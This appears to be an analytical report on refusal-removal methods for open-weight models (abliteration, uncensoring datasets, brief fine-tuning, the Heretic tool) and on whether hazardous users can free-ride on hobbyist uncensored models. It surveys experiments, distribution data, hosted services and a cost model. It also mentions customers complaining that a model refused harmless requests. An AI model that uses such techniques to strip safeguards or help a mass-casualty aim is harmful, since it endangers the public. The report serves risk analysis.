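# Whether general-purpose refusal-removal tools let rare dangerous users do without a community of their own

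## How open models learn to refuse, and what it means to remove refusal

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI all publish such models, usually after training them to decline requests for help with crime, abuse or weapons. Hobbyists undo that part of the training, mostly for reasons unrelated to weapons, and post the altered models for others to use. A few of the people who use them may be hazardous users, meaning people who want help with a mass-casualty attack. The question is whether hazardous users can just use the hobbyists' models, or whether serious misuse would take a specialist community, meaning a group that shares and improves models for one hazardous purpose.

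Much of the answer turns on what a refusal actually is inside a model, and on when in its training the model acquires it.

### Knowledge first, refusal afterwards

A model's parameters, or weights, are billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) likens them to the knobs and dials of a machine. Anyone with the file of weights has the model itself. Customers of a closed model such as Anthropic's Claude instead send requests to the company's computers, and the company can filter those requests, keep records and shut accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reports that Anthropic recently banned accounts whose holders had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Nobody can impose such a ban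 when the model runs on the user's own machine.

Releasing an open model is also irreversible. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert synthesis that governments commissioned, that hosting sites can take a model down, which deters many casual users, but that no one can recall the copies people have already saved or posted elsewhere.

Developers build these models in two main stages. In pre-training, the model acquires broad knowledge from billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training takes less computing power and shapes how the model behaves. Developers show it sample answers, reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they don't. Safety training is part of post-training. People or other AI systems label outputs as safe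 or unsafe, and the model learns from these labels to refuse certain requests.

So a model learns the chemistry before it learns to refuse to discuss it. Safety training mostly changes whether the model answers, not what it could produce if it didn't refuse, and this explains most of what happens when refusal is removed.

Developers can filter dangerous material out of the data before pre-training. The knowledge is then missing, or at least reduced, and making the model more willing to answer will not recover it. This safeguard acts on the model's knowledge and is separate from safety training. Some safety training also aims for something other than outright refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes a newer approach that trains a model to give a safe answer where it can. OpenAI used this approach for GPT-5 Thinking, having trained the earlier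 o3 to refuse. Both are closed models, and the experiments described below all concern the older method of training models to refuse.

### Three ways to remove refusal

Refusal removal is any lasting change to a model that stops it from refusing requests its developer trained it to refuse. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get past a refusal without changing the model.

Abliteration edits a model's parameters directly, without further training. It alters the part of the model's internal processing that carries refusal and leaves most of the rest unchanged. The person doing it needs either to understand how such models work internally or to have a program written by someone who does. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of criminal use, describes abliteration as cheaper than methods that involve training.

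An uncensoring dataset is a set of training examples chosen so that a model trained on it no longer refuses. Lin and colleagues find two kinds in circulation, those with the refusals deleted and those that contain harmful material outright. The labour is in gathering and cleaning the examples, so once a dataset is public, others can train new models on it without repeating that work.

Someone can also retrain a model on a few examples, perhaps ten or a hundred. This also changes the parameters through training, but one person can assemble the examples, and the training run is short and cheap.

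All three are general-purpose. Someone who wants a model to write violent fiction without lecturing them does not have to specify fiction, and the resulting model also refuses less on other subjects. The person removing refusal does not need to know any biology or chemistry. Domain-specific training, by contrast, is further training meant to make a model more capable in one field, not just more willing. If a specialist community had anything to offer, this kind of training would be an obvious candidate.

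### What the early experiments found

The experiments that established these findings date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that newer ones have long since surpassed. Those experiments are still the reason researchers regard refusal as a thin layer.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, retrained two models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed commercial model that OpenAI let customers customise, and a small open model from Meta's Llama 2 family. They tested the models on 330 requests across eleven categories of prohibited use and used GPT-4 to rate how harmful each answer was. Retraining GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and made it responsive to nearly any harmful instruction. Developers had used thousands or even millions of data points for safety training, and a hundred examples or fewer largely undid it. Retraining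 on ordinary, harmless data also weakened safety, but less, so a customer with no bad intentions could end up with a less safe model.

Removing refusal can be cheap on large models as well as small ones. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned the largest Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion parameters and which they describe as the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release. They spent less than $200 and used a single graphics processor. On a benchmark they wrote themselves, the original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests and the altered one refused 5. Scores on two general tests did not fall and, if anything, rose slightly.

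The benchmark in that experiment also had 103 questions about copyright, a subject absent from the retraining examples. With those included, the altered model still refused only 1.9 per cent of the time. Removing refusal on some subjects had largely removed it on another. A dangerous user would be relying on this spread across subjects, since the hobbyist who made the model was probably not thinking about weapons.

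Lermen and colleagues prudently withheld the altered weights, the dataset and the exact method, but this did not slow the field for long.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) investigated why refusal is so easy to remove. A model's internal state at a given moment is a long list of numbers, which you can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. In each of 13 open chat models, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, they found one direction in that space that governed refusal. When they erased it, the model stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it to harmless requests, the model refused those, even though it still had the knowledge to answer. Asked for the benefits of yoga, one model replied that yoga could be dangerous and that it was unable to help. Building the erasure permanently into the weights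 of a 70-billion-parameter model cost less than $5 in computing.

The edited models scored about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic. Llama 3 70B scored 79.8 on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, compared with 79.9 before the edit. The exception was TruthfulQA, which covers conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation. The largest model in each family scored 1.0 to 3.5 points lower on it after the edit.

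The results in that paper are more limited than its title may suggest, because the edit worked better on some models than on others. On a standard set of harmful requests, edited Qwen models complied at least 78 per cent of the time. Edited Llama 2 models complied between 4 and 23 per cent of the time under the benchmark's usual conditions, and between 61 and 80 per cent under different ones. Arditi and colleagues call the work an existence proof and warn that it may not carry over to larger or future models. They also say they don't know what the direction means, and that it might represent something like "danger" rather than refusal itself.

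*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares eleven sets of refusals and finds that each has its own direction, though all share a common core. The directions for safety refusals are closer to one another than to those for refusals of requests that are vague or beyond the model's abilities. Erasing one direction left other refusal components in place. Removal may therefore be a little less general than the copyright result suggests, and an altered model could still refuse some requests on subjects that whoever altered it never tested.

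*Minionese* (2026), a paper on safety across languages, describes how Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a model's internal signal that a request is harmful from its signal to refuse. A jailbreak could suppress the refusal while leaving the recognition of harm intact.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) examined whether developers could train refusal in more deeply, comparing three methods of safety training on three open models of eight or nine billion parameters. The choice of method changed how refusal works inside the model, but no method produced refusal that was at once spread beyond a few fragile components, harmless to general ability and open to correction by small edits. The last of these aims is in tension with the first, at least for a model that anyone may edit.

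Together, the experiments strongly suggest that an altered model writing about a forbidden subject draws almost entirely on what it knew before. Ten examples cannot teach a model eleven categories of wrongdoing, and abliteration teaches it nothing. The experiments don't establish whether the model's answers are correct or useful. Qi and colleagues scored how harmful an answer looked, and Lermen and colleagues counted refusals, but neither team had a specialist check whether the instructions would work.

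Removing refusal from an open model already cost very little in 2023, but it still took skill. According to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of altered models and their publishers, removal required a working knowledge of a model's internals until November 2025. An automated tool has since taken over most of that work. The head of one AI security company told WXXI News that the task used to be a job for a senior data scientist and that anyone with internet access and a cheap laptop can now do it.

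### What it would mean for a community to be unnecessary

A person with a hazardous aim can download a published uncensored model, one from which hobbyists have removed the refusals, and free-ride on their work. Whether that person also needs a specialist community depends on uplift, meaning what a person can achieve with a model beyond what they could achieve with other available sources. The community is unnecessary if its model would give about the same uplift as the hobbyists' model. But the two could match for quite different reasons.

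General tools might suffice if the published model already knows enough, refusal was the main obstacle, and removing it did little damage to the model. Both models would then give a lot of uplift, which is the free ride in its full sense. This holds only if the dangerous knowledge survived any filtering of the training data, the answers are good enough to act on, and domain-specific training adds little.

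A lone expert may never have needed a community or the hobbyists' published models. A person skilled in machine learning could always have removed the refusals alone; Lermen's team was three people with one graphics processor. Automation has made that skill far less important for removing refusals, though it may still matter for domain-specific training. A person skilled in the hazardous field itself may get little from any model, whether or not it refuses. Bengio and colleagues report a continuing debate over whether harmful AI capabilities mainly make existing experts more efficient or mainly enable novices. If the danger comes from experts who could manage alone, they need neither the community nor the hobbyists, and it would be a mistake to blame the published models for what they do.

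The barrier may also lie outside the model. A biological weapon takes materials, equipment and practised hands, none of which comes in a download. Among the safeguards that Bengio and colleagues discuss is the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which is meant to keep the material from a malicious buyer whatever that buyer has read. On this reading both models give little uplift because the person stays stuck, and a group that shared nothing but better models would leave them stuck as well. (A group that shared laboratory skill or materials would be another matter, but then its models would not be the main thing to worry about.)

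One way to distinguish these explanations is to imagine that every uncensored model and removal tool vanished tomorrow. If general tools are sufficient for hazardous users, many of those users would lose something they could not replace alone, and they would have a reason to form a specialist community. A machine-learning expert would lose only a little time and money, and someone who cannot get the necessary materials would be no worse off. The answer may differ between users, and it would be surprising if the same explanation held for both cyberattacks and pathogens.

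The most common measurement in this literature is the compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers, but it cannot show which of the three readings is correct. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) reports on a safety benchmark from the nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism, on which one of Meta's models scored 97 out of 100 before abliteration and about 3 after. The nonprofit cautions in its own report that a low score shows only that a model supplied the requested material, not whether anyone could use it. We should expect a drop that large if general tools suffice, but also if the user is an expert who needed no help or a novice who will never manage the laboratory work.

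## Who makes uncensored models, why, and how they spread

A dangerous user can free-ride only if other people remove refusals from models and publish the results. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 producers who did this on one hosting site between January 2024 and early March 2026. Those who have publicly explained why they do it give reasons unrelated to weapons, and their models often reach users through strangers who had no part in making them.

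### Why people remove refusals

The fullest early defence of uncensored models was *Uncensored Models*, a May 2023 essay by the developer Eric Hartford. He had published four altered models, and people kept asking him how he had made them. Hartford writes that a company's public chatbot should resist answering questions about making bombs or methamphetamine, and he thinks OpenAI's choices are pretty good for general purposes. But he objects to having those choices built into a model that he runs himself.

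Hartford's complaint was partly political. Many open models of the time had been trained on conversations written by ChatGPT, so they picked up its refusals too. He believed those refusals reflected American law and popular culture, with a liberal slant, and he wanted Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each to be able to have their own model. Refusals also got in the way of lawful uses. A novelist may need a character who tortures people, erotic role-play is legal even if some people disapprove of it, and someone may be curious about how a bomb works without wanting to build one. Hartford also expected his computer, like his toaster and his car, to do what he wanted without arguing. He made a technical argument as well, that anyone who wants to give a model different limits has to start from one that has none.

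The bomb example is awkward for Hartford's argument. He is right that curiosity about a bomb is a long way from building one, but the difference lies in the person asking, and a model that answers the curious will also answer everyone else. In *GPT-4's Rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, he published a reply he had asked GPT-4 to write, which included the objection that he had neglected the risk of misuse. He said that both sides had some validity but that his own argument was stronger.

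Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the removal tool Heretic, is more concerned with who decides what is acceptable. He told NPR, in the report that WXXI News carried, that a "very small set of entities" decides this, and he finds the resulting intellectual climate stifling. He sees a language model as similar to a search engine and accepts that criminals will use it, because people can misuse any tool. He also fears that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will stay powerful permanently. His argument doesn't depend on anyone wanting to write fiction, and it supports access for everyone, including dangerous users.

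Many people dislike needless refusals. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, customers complained that it refused harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. Fable 5 is a closed model, so those customers could not remove its refusals, but they could switch to an open model whose refusals someone else had removed.

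Security work is a more specific reason to want an uncensored model. A company testing its defences needs someone to play the attacker, and a model that refuses to write attacks is not much help. Noam Schwartz, head of the AI security company Alice, told NPR that models without guardrails are useful for cybersecurity research and for catching bad actors. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counterterrorism research consortium in Nebraska, said that police might use one to simulate a terrorist attack.

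We can't infer the motives of a thousand producers from two well-known developers, and people rarely volunteer a discreditable motive. The applications others build with the models offer a partial check. 10a Labs sorted 1,643 applications that use uncensored models and found that 37 per cent were general chatbots, 16 per cent were cybersecurity tools and 16 per cent processed documents. Only 92, or under 6 per cent, were for sexual role-play or stories, which is fewer than the models' reputation suggests, though general chatbots can serve the same purpose. 10a Labs also judged a quarter of the applications to be malicious by design, so the ordinary motives are not the only ones.

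Producers seem to alter whatever good model is available, rather than picking Chinese models in order to undo Chinese political censorship. The share of newly posted uncensored models with a Chinese base rose from 1 per cent in early 2024 to 55 per cent in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed between 43 and 51 per cent. 10a Labs attributes the rise to availability. Most of these Chinese models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, which is popular everywhere, and several of the busiest producers still work mainly on Western models.

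### From the producer to an ordinary computer

10a Labs provides the most detailed account of what happens after a producer publishes. The team searched Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, with 55 search terms, some of them in Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything that 15 known prolific producers had posted. This gave 17,727 candidate repositories, which are pages with their own sets of files, usually for one version of one model. GPT-5, a language model, then sorted them and rejected about 30 per cent as irrelevant. The remaining 12,360 were made up of 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 blends of an uncensored model with another model, and 178 datasets.

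No human checked GPT-5's sorting, and 10a Labs did not measure its error rate, so the exact totals are uncertain. The sample is probably also biased, because the team collected everything from the prolific producers it already knew about but found others only if their pages contained certain keywords. This may make production look more concentrated than it is.

Most people can run only the compressed copies. A redistributor compresses or repackages a producer's model so that it works on an ordinary computer. Compression here mostly means storing each parameter with less precision. A model with eight billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and about 4 gigabytes at half a byte, which a decent laptop can hold in memory. The model loses some quality, but usually not much unless the compression is severe.

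Producers and redistributors are mostly different people. 10a Labs counted at least 1,011 redistributors, and only 24 per cent of producers also redistribute. It saw no sign that the two groups coordinate. Redistributors take models from producers' public pages, and some take requests from users. A model can therefore spread even if its producer doesn't care whether anyone else can run it and its redistributor doesn't know how to remove refusals.

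Redistribution is also much more concentrated than production. Among producers, 61 per cent published only one uncensored model, while three accounts made 52 per cent of all the compressed copies. The largest account made 2,905 of them, using a partly automated system and a public request page with roughly 3,000 discussions. The third-largest describes itself as part of the same team as the largest, so one team accounts for about 40 per cent of the copies.

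That third account has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, and its 364 uncensored ones are incidental. (10a Labs gives their share of the account's output as 6 per cent, but 364 out of 26,000 is about 1.4 per cent.) The second-place account, by contrast, picked models by looking for words associated with uncensoring. The list also includes a community of about 4,000 members that converts models for Apple computers and a three-person automated conversion service. Much of the redistribution is therefore a by-product of the larger hobby of running language models at home. If producers stopped removing refusals, most of these people would presumably go on converting models.

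Redistributors made an average of 2.4 copies of each original, but one producer's 192 originals account for about 1,800 copies, more than nine each. The average for all other originals is a little under two. Redistributors copy popular models often and may not copy obscure ones at all. Once a model has been copied this way, it exists in several accounts, in several formats and on more than one site, so its availability no longer depends on the producer and it is harder to take down.

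A developer's legal terms don't always carry over to models derived from the original. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced how models on Hugging Face descend from one another. They found that licences tend to become more permissive in later versions, sometimes in conflict with the original terms, and that documentation gets shorter. Their study covers models of all kinds, and most of the people involved are not trying to evade anything.

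The last link is the application, a program that puts a chat window or some other function on top of a model. 10a Labs searched GitHub, a site for sharing code, and narrowed 44,705 candidates to the 1,643 applications mentioned above. Thirty per cent of them use Dolphin, Hartford's family of models. 10a Labs attributes Dolphin's lead mainly to its being available by default in Ollama, a popular program and library for running models on one's own machine. The instructions for 43 per cent of the applications mention Ollama, and those for 14 per cent mention downloading directly from Hugging Face.

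Few of these applications have much of a following. Together they have about 11,600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, or an average of seven each. But 10a Labs also found that 110 of them connect to the messaging service Telegram, where someone with no technical skill can chat with the model.

### What automation changed

Heretic automates abliteration, and the process can take as little as a few minutes, according to WXXI News. 10a Labs found no original models made with Heretic in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of that month's output. In early 2026, Heretic accounted for 54 per cent of new original models.

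| | Before Heretic | After Heretic |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 22 months | 4.5 months |
| Original uncensored models per month | about 89 | about 338 |
| Producers identified to date | about 640 | at least 1,055 |

Heretic does not seem to explain the whole rise. If a little over half of the 338 came from Heretic, about 155 a month did not, which is still well above 89. Some of the 155 may be unlabelled Heretic models. 10a Labs could not identify the method used for 21 per cent of all the originals, and could identify it for another 17 per cent only as some form of abliteration. Interest in uncensored models may also have been growing anyway, helped by a larger choice of good models to alter.

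Heretic seems to have changed producers' habits as well as their number. Slightly under half of those who used it published only one model, compared with 69 to 75 per cent of those who used methods that involve retraining. Heretic's users made 4.6 models each on average, while people who retrained models on data with the refusals filtered out made 2.1. One account used Heretic on models from 72 families in 79 days. At that rate, a producer doesn't need any particular interest in a model to alter it, and producers will probably alter newly released models more or less routinely.

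Yet the growth in applications started before Heretic existed. Developers were creating about 30 a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025, with the acceleration beginning in mid-2025. 10a Labs notes that Ollama matured as a way of distributing models at that time, and concludes that the number of applications depends more closely on ease of installation than on the number of models available.

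The timing rules out Heretic as the cause of that acceleration. It is weaker evidence that Ollama was the cause, because open models were improving over the same months and a better model is a good reason to build an application. Still, the applications' own instructions make heavy use of Ollama, which supports that explanation. Well over a thousand uncensored models were already available before Heretic appeared. People who only wanted to use one seem to have lacked an easy way to run it, and they got that some months before removing refusals became easy.

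### Why the counts disagree

Published totals for uncensored models differ several-fold, even within a single survey. 10a Labs reports 3,471 when counting only originals and 12,360 when counting every related repository. NPR found over 6,000 abliterated models listed on Hugging Face in 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. 10a Labs also cites a total of 8,608 from Sokhansanj and one of about 11,000 from Lin and colleagues, who used machine learning and a small set of known examples to infer which models were uncensored.

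The figures differ partly because the sources count different things. NPR's figure is for abliterated models, so it should exclude models retrained on an uncensoring dataset, while 10a Labs counts both. The figures also depend on when the models were counted, since monthly output nearly quadrupled during one study's collection period.

Copies account for much of the rest. Laufer and colleagues give an example unrelated to refusals, IBM's language model Granite 3.1. When they took their snapshot, 146 other models on Hugging Face descended from it, over five generations. Of the eighteen made directly from IBM's original, five were retrained versions and thirteen were compressed copies. The whole family would count as one model in a tally of base models and as 147 in a tally of repositories. Every total for uncensored models also depends on which of these is counted.

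All of these counts also miss some models. About a third of the models that Laufer and colleagues examined had no descriptive page, and a search for words such as "uncensored" will not find a model whose producer never used them. 10a Labs looked only at Hugging Face and public GitHub projects, so it left out Chinese hosting sites, private collections and direct downloads. Still, even 12,360 repositories are well under 1 per cent of the 1.86 million models of all kinds that Laufer and colleagues recorded on Hugging Face.

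Download figures are larger and harder to interpret. Orr (2026) claims in *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* that thousands of altered models have been downloaded millions of times. Orr co-founded Alice, which sells protection against this kind of threat. Download counts can also overstate the number of users, because one enthusiast may download dozens of models and automated systems download them too.

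Whether the total is 3,471 or 12,360 hardly matters to someone who needs one good model. It would be more useful to know how many of the most capable open models have a working uncensored version and how soon after release it appears, but the totals don't show this. The 10a Labs data do show that 41 per cent of entries have between three and eight billion parameters, a convenient size for laptops and home graphics cards but much smaller than the strongest open models.

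### Renting a model instead of running one

The strongest open models need far more memory than a home computer has, which for a while kept many people with ordinary equipment on small models. Hosted access removes this limit. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* explains that people can run an open-weight model on their own machines or have a provider run it in the cloud. When the provider hosts a model without refusals, the customer needs only a browser and a means of payment.

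Venice.ai was doing this before the most recent wave of publicity. Its catalogue of 144 models includes mainstream ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as well as several it advertises as uncensored, one of them made with Heretic. Cost is no obstacle, since 10a Labs lists one of the uncensored text models at $0.20 per million input tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words.

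Venice also paid Hartford, Dolphin's creator, to make an uncensored version of a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral. Venice reports that this version refuses 2.2 per cent of the time. Venice commissioned it for its own product, but people could also run it at home for free. Community redistributors then made 73 copies of it, and 77 projects on GitHub use either the model or Venice's service.

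The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had also funded Hartford's work earlier, according to 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds Uncensored AI*. The firm said it did so because people behind open-source AI projects often lack the resources to finish or maintain them. Hobbyists produce most uncensored models, sometimes with outside funding.

Abliteration.ai, a company in Palo Alto, has attracted the most attention. Gizmodo reports that the company dates from 2025 and launched a new model at the end of August 2026, though the service is sometimes described as having begun that month. The company made the model by removing the refusals from GLM-5.3, which the Chinese developer Z.ai had released earlier in August. *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’* (Wright, 2026) reports that the company added a cheaper model in October, based on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. The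 name of the DeepSeek version ends in 1017, and if that stands for 17 October, the altered model was on sale six days later.

Abliteration.ai says that the version of GLM-5.3 it sells kept the original's reasoning and coding ability unchanged, but the Combating Terrorism Center warns that abliterating the largest models is uncertain and in many cases makes them worse.

Abliteration.ai presents itself as a supplier to professionals. Its web page, *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, lists security testers, content moderation teams, machine-learning researchers and defence contractors as intended customers. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting, says that a co-founder who goes by Devon wants defenders to be able to "move as fast as possible" by imitating attackers. Some security firms told TechCrunch that they value such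 tools for advanced testing, while others would rather retrain existing models themselves.

Anyone else can use the service. SC Media reports that the company has no robust identity checks, and Fame Systems, which publishes on cybersecurity, adds that for regular access the company doesn't store customers' requests or the model's answers. According to Wright, TechCrunch's reporters found that the model would write code to steal passwords saved in the Chrome browser and would answer a request about cultivating a dangerous pathogen, though this doesn't show that the code or the answer would work.

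The service does have limits. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the models will not write about child sexual abuse or self-harm. Customers can also set their own rules for whether the system allows, refuses, rewrites or redacts a request, or passes it to a person for review. These rules make sense for a business that worries about what its employees or users might ask, but they do little to stop a dangerous customer, because he would write the rules himself.

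## Why a tool built for many can serve a few who never meet

A dangerous user who downloads an uncensored model did nothing to help make it, and its producer will probably never know he exists. Economists have long studied this kind of free riding, mostly because it can stop a group from getting something all its members want. Hobbyists supply uncensored models despite it, for reasons that also explain why a stranger with a very different aim can use them.

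### Why nobody has to organise the supply

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes how a good that many people want can go unmade. If the good reaches everyone whether or not they helped make it, and each person would lose more by contributing than their own contribution would bring them, each does better by leaving the work to others. If enough people reason this way, the good never gets made. Hume saw that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the first book-length study of the problem, explained why it gets worse as groups grow.

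By this reasoning, hazardous users should cooperate fairly easily, since they are few and each might gain a lot. Their main difficulty is finding one another. The encyclopedia distinguishes free-rider problems, which come from conflicting interests, from coordination problems, in which people would all gain from meeting but lack the information to do it. Someone planning a mass-casualty attack can't advertise for partners, and anyone who replies may be a police officer.

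Hobbyists don't need partners to remove a model's refusals. If one member of a group gains enough from a good to justify making it alone, that member will make it whatever the others do. An earlier version of the encyclopedia's entry makes much the same point about small subgroups, and adds that the contributors can't punish free riders by withdrawing without harming their own interests. Removing refusals now takes so little money and time that one person who wants a model for their own stories has reason enough to do it.

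That explains why people make uncensored models but not why they post them. In 2003, Eric von Hippel and Georg von Krogh, who study innovation, took up the same question about open-source software, which programmers were writing in their own time and then giving away. This looks irrational if the code is the only reward. They argued that much of the reward comes from doing the work. The programmer enjoys the work, learns from it and ends up with software that fits their own needs, while someone who only downloads the code misses most of this. The programmer therefore loses little by giving the code away, and may gain a reputation or improvements from other people.

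The explanation fits what the better-known producers have said about themselves. It also means that free riders don't discourage producers, because a download takes nothing away from the producer or from other users, and a producer who did the work to learn or to build a reputation has already been rewarded.

### One good model is enough

How much a free rider gets depends on how individual contributions combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared three rules. Write x₁, x₂ and so on for what each person contributes, and X for the amount that everyone ends up with:

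- Under the summation rule, X is the total of all the contributions, as when people pay into a common fund.
- Under the weakest-link rule, X is the smallest contribution, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain.
- Under the best-shot rule, X is the largest contribution, as when many people look for a cure and everyone can use the best one found.

Uncensored versions of a given model come close to following the best-shot rule, because a user needs only one that works. If a thousand producers alter the same model, the user benefits from the best version he can find, and the other 999 serve only as backups in case it disappears. Stopping nine in ten producers would leave him just as well supplied, as long as the best version or one nearly as good survived.

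Hirshleifer showed that people undersupply best-shot goods even more than ordinary shared goods, because each can hope that somebody else will provide them. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this with players who moved one after another and found the most free riding under the best-shot rule, as the theory predicts.

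Yet over a thousand producers have published uncensored models, so these models don't seem to be undersupplied. The most likely reason is that automated tools make removing refusals easy, and people wait for someone else to act only when acting is a burden. Producers also want somewhat different things, such as a model that fits a particular graphics card or writes in a particular style. If removal took much more effort, more people would wait for someone else and far fewer would do it themselves, but one published success would still supply everyone.

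The rule is only approximate, because which version is best depends on the purpose. The version that writes the liveliest fiction may not answer technical questions most accurately, and a dangerous user may have trouble telling which version does.

Even so, both kinds of user want much the same thing, a model that no longer refuses but can still reason. A novelist needs it to keep track of a plot, and a security tester needs its code to run, so producers have good reason to remove refusals with as little damage as possible. They can check for damage by comparing the altered model with the original on general tests. A hazardous user benefits from this work without having to ask for it, so he never has to tell anyone what he wants the model for.

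Hobbyists don't check everything a dangerous user might care about. If an edit damaged a model's grasp of some narrow branch of microbiology, a specialist community would notice, but few hobbyists would notice or complain, and general test scores might barely move. Hobbyists also prefer models small enough to run on home computers, while someone with a difficult technical aim might prefer a much larger one, even if it runs slowly or requires rented hardware.

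### A small model of the decision

A simple inequality shows when a hazardous user would need other people. Let *B* be the benefit he expects from his plan, by his own lights and allowing for the chance that it fails. Let *a* be the cost of adopting a published uncensored model, and *r* the cost of all the work that remains once he has it, from checking its answers to obtaining materials. The costs include time, money and the risk of arrest. He goes ahead alone if

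*a* + *r* < *B*.

Adopting the tool takes little effort, but the user still has to find a working model, get it running and trust the stranger who posted it. Criminals who download free hacking tools already run that risk. SecurityWeek's *New Campaigns Distribute Malware via Open Source Hacking Tools* reports that researchers at two security firms found over 100 GitHub accounts distributing such tools containing hidden malware, and that novice cybercriminals were among the targets.

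Now suppose that *n* people with similar aims share the remaining work. Each pays *a*, a share *r*/*n* of the work, and a further cost *c* for finding the others and trusting them not to talk. The group makes a difference only if

*a* + *r*/*n* + *c* < *B* < *a* + *r*.

Each person would go ahead as part of the group (the left-hand side) but not alone (the right-hand side).

These numbers are invented and have no units. Let *B* be 100, *a* be 5 and *c* be 20, and suppose the group has four members.

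| Remaining work, *r* | Cost to one person alone | Cost to each of four members | Who goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25 | 30 | One person, who would lose by joining a group |
| 200 | 205 | 75 | Only the group |
| 400 | 405 | 125 | Nobody |

Whether one person needs a group depends on *r*. Below 95, one person can manage with only the published model. Between 95 and 300, only the group of four can manage. Above 300, the work isn't worthwhile even for the group. A bigger group could take on more work, but *c* would presumably rise with each recruit, because each one might go to the police.

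The middle row depends heavily on how much of the work people can share. A better model or a corrected set of instructions is as easy to copy as the original. Practice at a laboratory bench is not, and each person has to get it for himself. Suppose half of the 200 is work of this kind. Each member then pays 5 for adoption, 100 for his own practice, 25 for his share of the rest and 20 for the group, which comes to 150, and the group no longer goes ahead. (Four people planning a single attack could divide the bench work as well, but that is a conspiracy, and they would need far more from one another than shared models.)

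Easy adoption therefore makes very little difference on its own. If hobbyists cut *a* from 5 to 0, the first turning point would move only from 95 to 100. The outcome depends almost entirely on *r*, which refusal removal reduces only if the model can give useful answers once it stops refusing.

The inequality also assumes that using the model is the easiest way to proceed. A person who could do the same thing with textbooks and search engines for less than *a* + *r* would get no uplift from the model, and its refusal would not affect him. People also act on their own estimates, which may be badly wrong. A novice who thinks *r* is 20 when it is 400 will start and probably fail, though he might still hurt someone.

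### What if he could have done it himself?

Published models with their refusals removed may matter less than they seem to, because a machine-learning expert can remove refusals himself in an afternoon. Downloading a hobbyist's model saves him that time but doesn't change his plans.

Bengio and colleagues discuss a similar test for releasing open-weight models in the first place. They define marginal risk as the extent to which a release increases risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. For an uncensored model, the comparison is with the original open model, which the user could have downloaded and altered himself. Call the cost of doing that *d*. Hobbyists change his decision only if

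*a* + *r* < *B* < *d* + *r*,

so that he would go ahead with a published model but not if he had to remove the refusals himself.

In the next three cases, *B* stays at 100 and *a* at 5. For a machine-learning expert, *d* might be 8. With *r* at 20, his total is 28 if he does everything himself and 25 if he uses a published model, so he goes ahead either way. For someone with no such training, *d* might be 90. With *r* still at 20, his total is 110 without the hobbyists' work and 25 with it, so he goes ahead only if he can use their work. A novice might have the same *d* but an *r* of 400. His total is 490 without their work and 405 with it, so he gives up either way.

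These are three bands of skill: experts who don't need the tools, people of middling skill for whom the tools may be decisive, and novices who fail at later steps. People in the middle band know little about machine learning, which makes *d* high, but they know enough about the hazardous field to use a model's answers, which keeps *r* low. They need the model because they don't know that field well enough to work out the answers easily themselves. The band may therefore be quite narrow.

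Bengio and colleagues give some support for separating the bands. They write that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards from open-weight models, but that "highly motivated malicious actors are a concern". They don't say how many such people there are or how skilled they are.

Greater motivation can move people into or out of the band that depends on hobbyists. If the middling user's *B* were 120 instead of 100, the 110 would no longer deter him. He would learn to remove refusals himself and no longer need the hobbyists for anything important. But someone whose *B* had been too low even with a published model might, with a similar rise, go ahead with one. Hobbyists therefore matter most to less determined people, who want to do harm but would give up if the preparation were tedious enough. These people are hard to count.

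Automation also complicates the test, because someone who runs Heretic on an open model has in one sense removed the refusals himself but still relies on a hobbyist's tool. A fair estimate of *d* has to assume that neither the tools nor the finished models exist. Otherwise it will understate the hobbyists' contribution.

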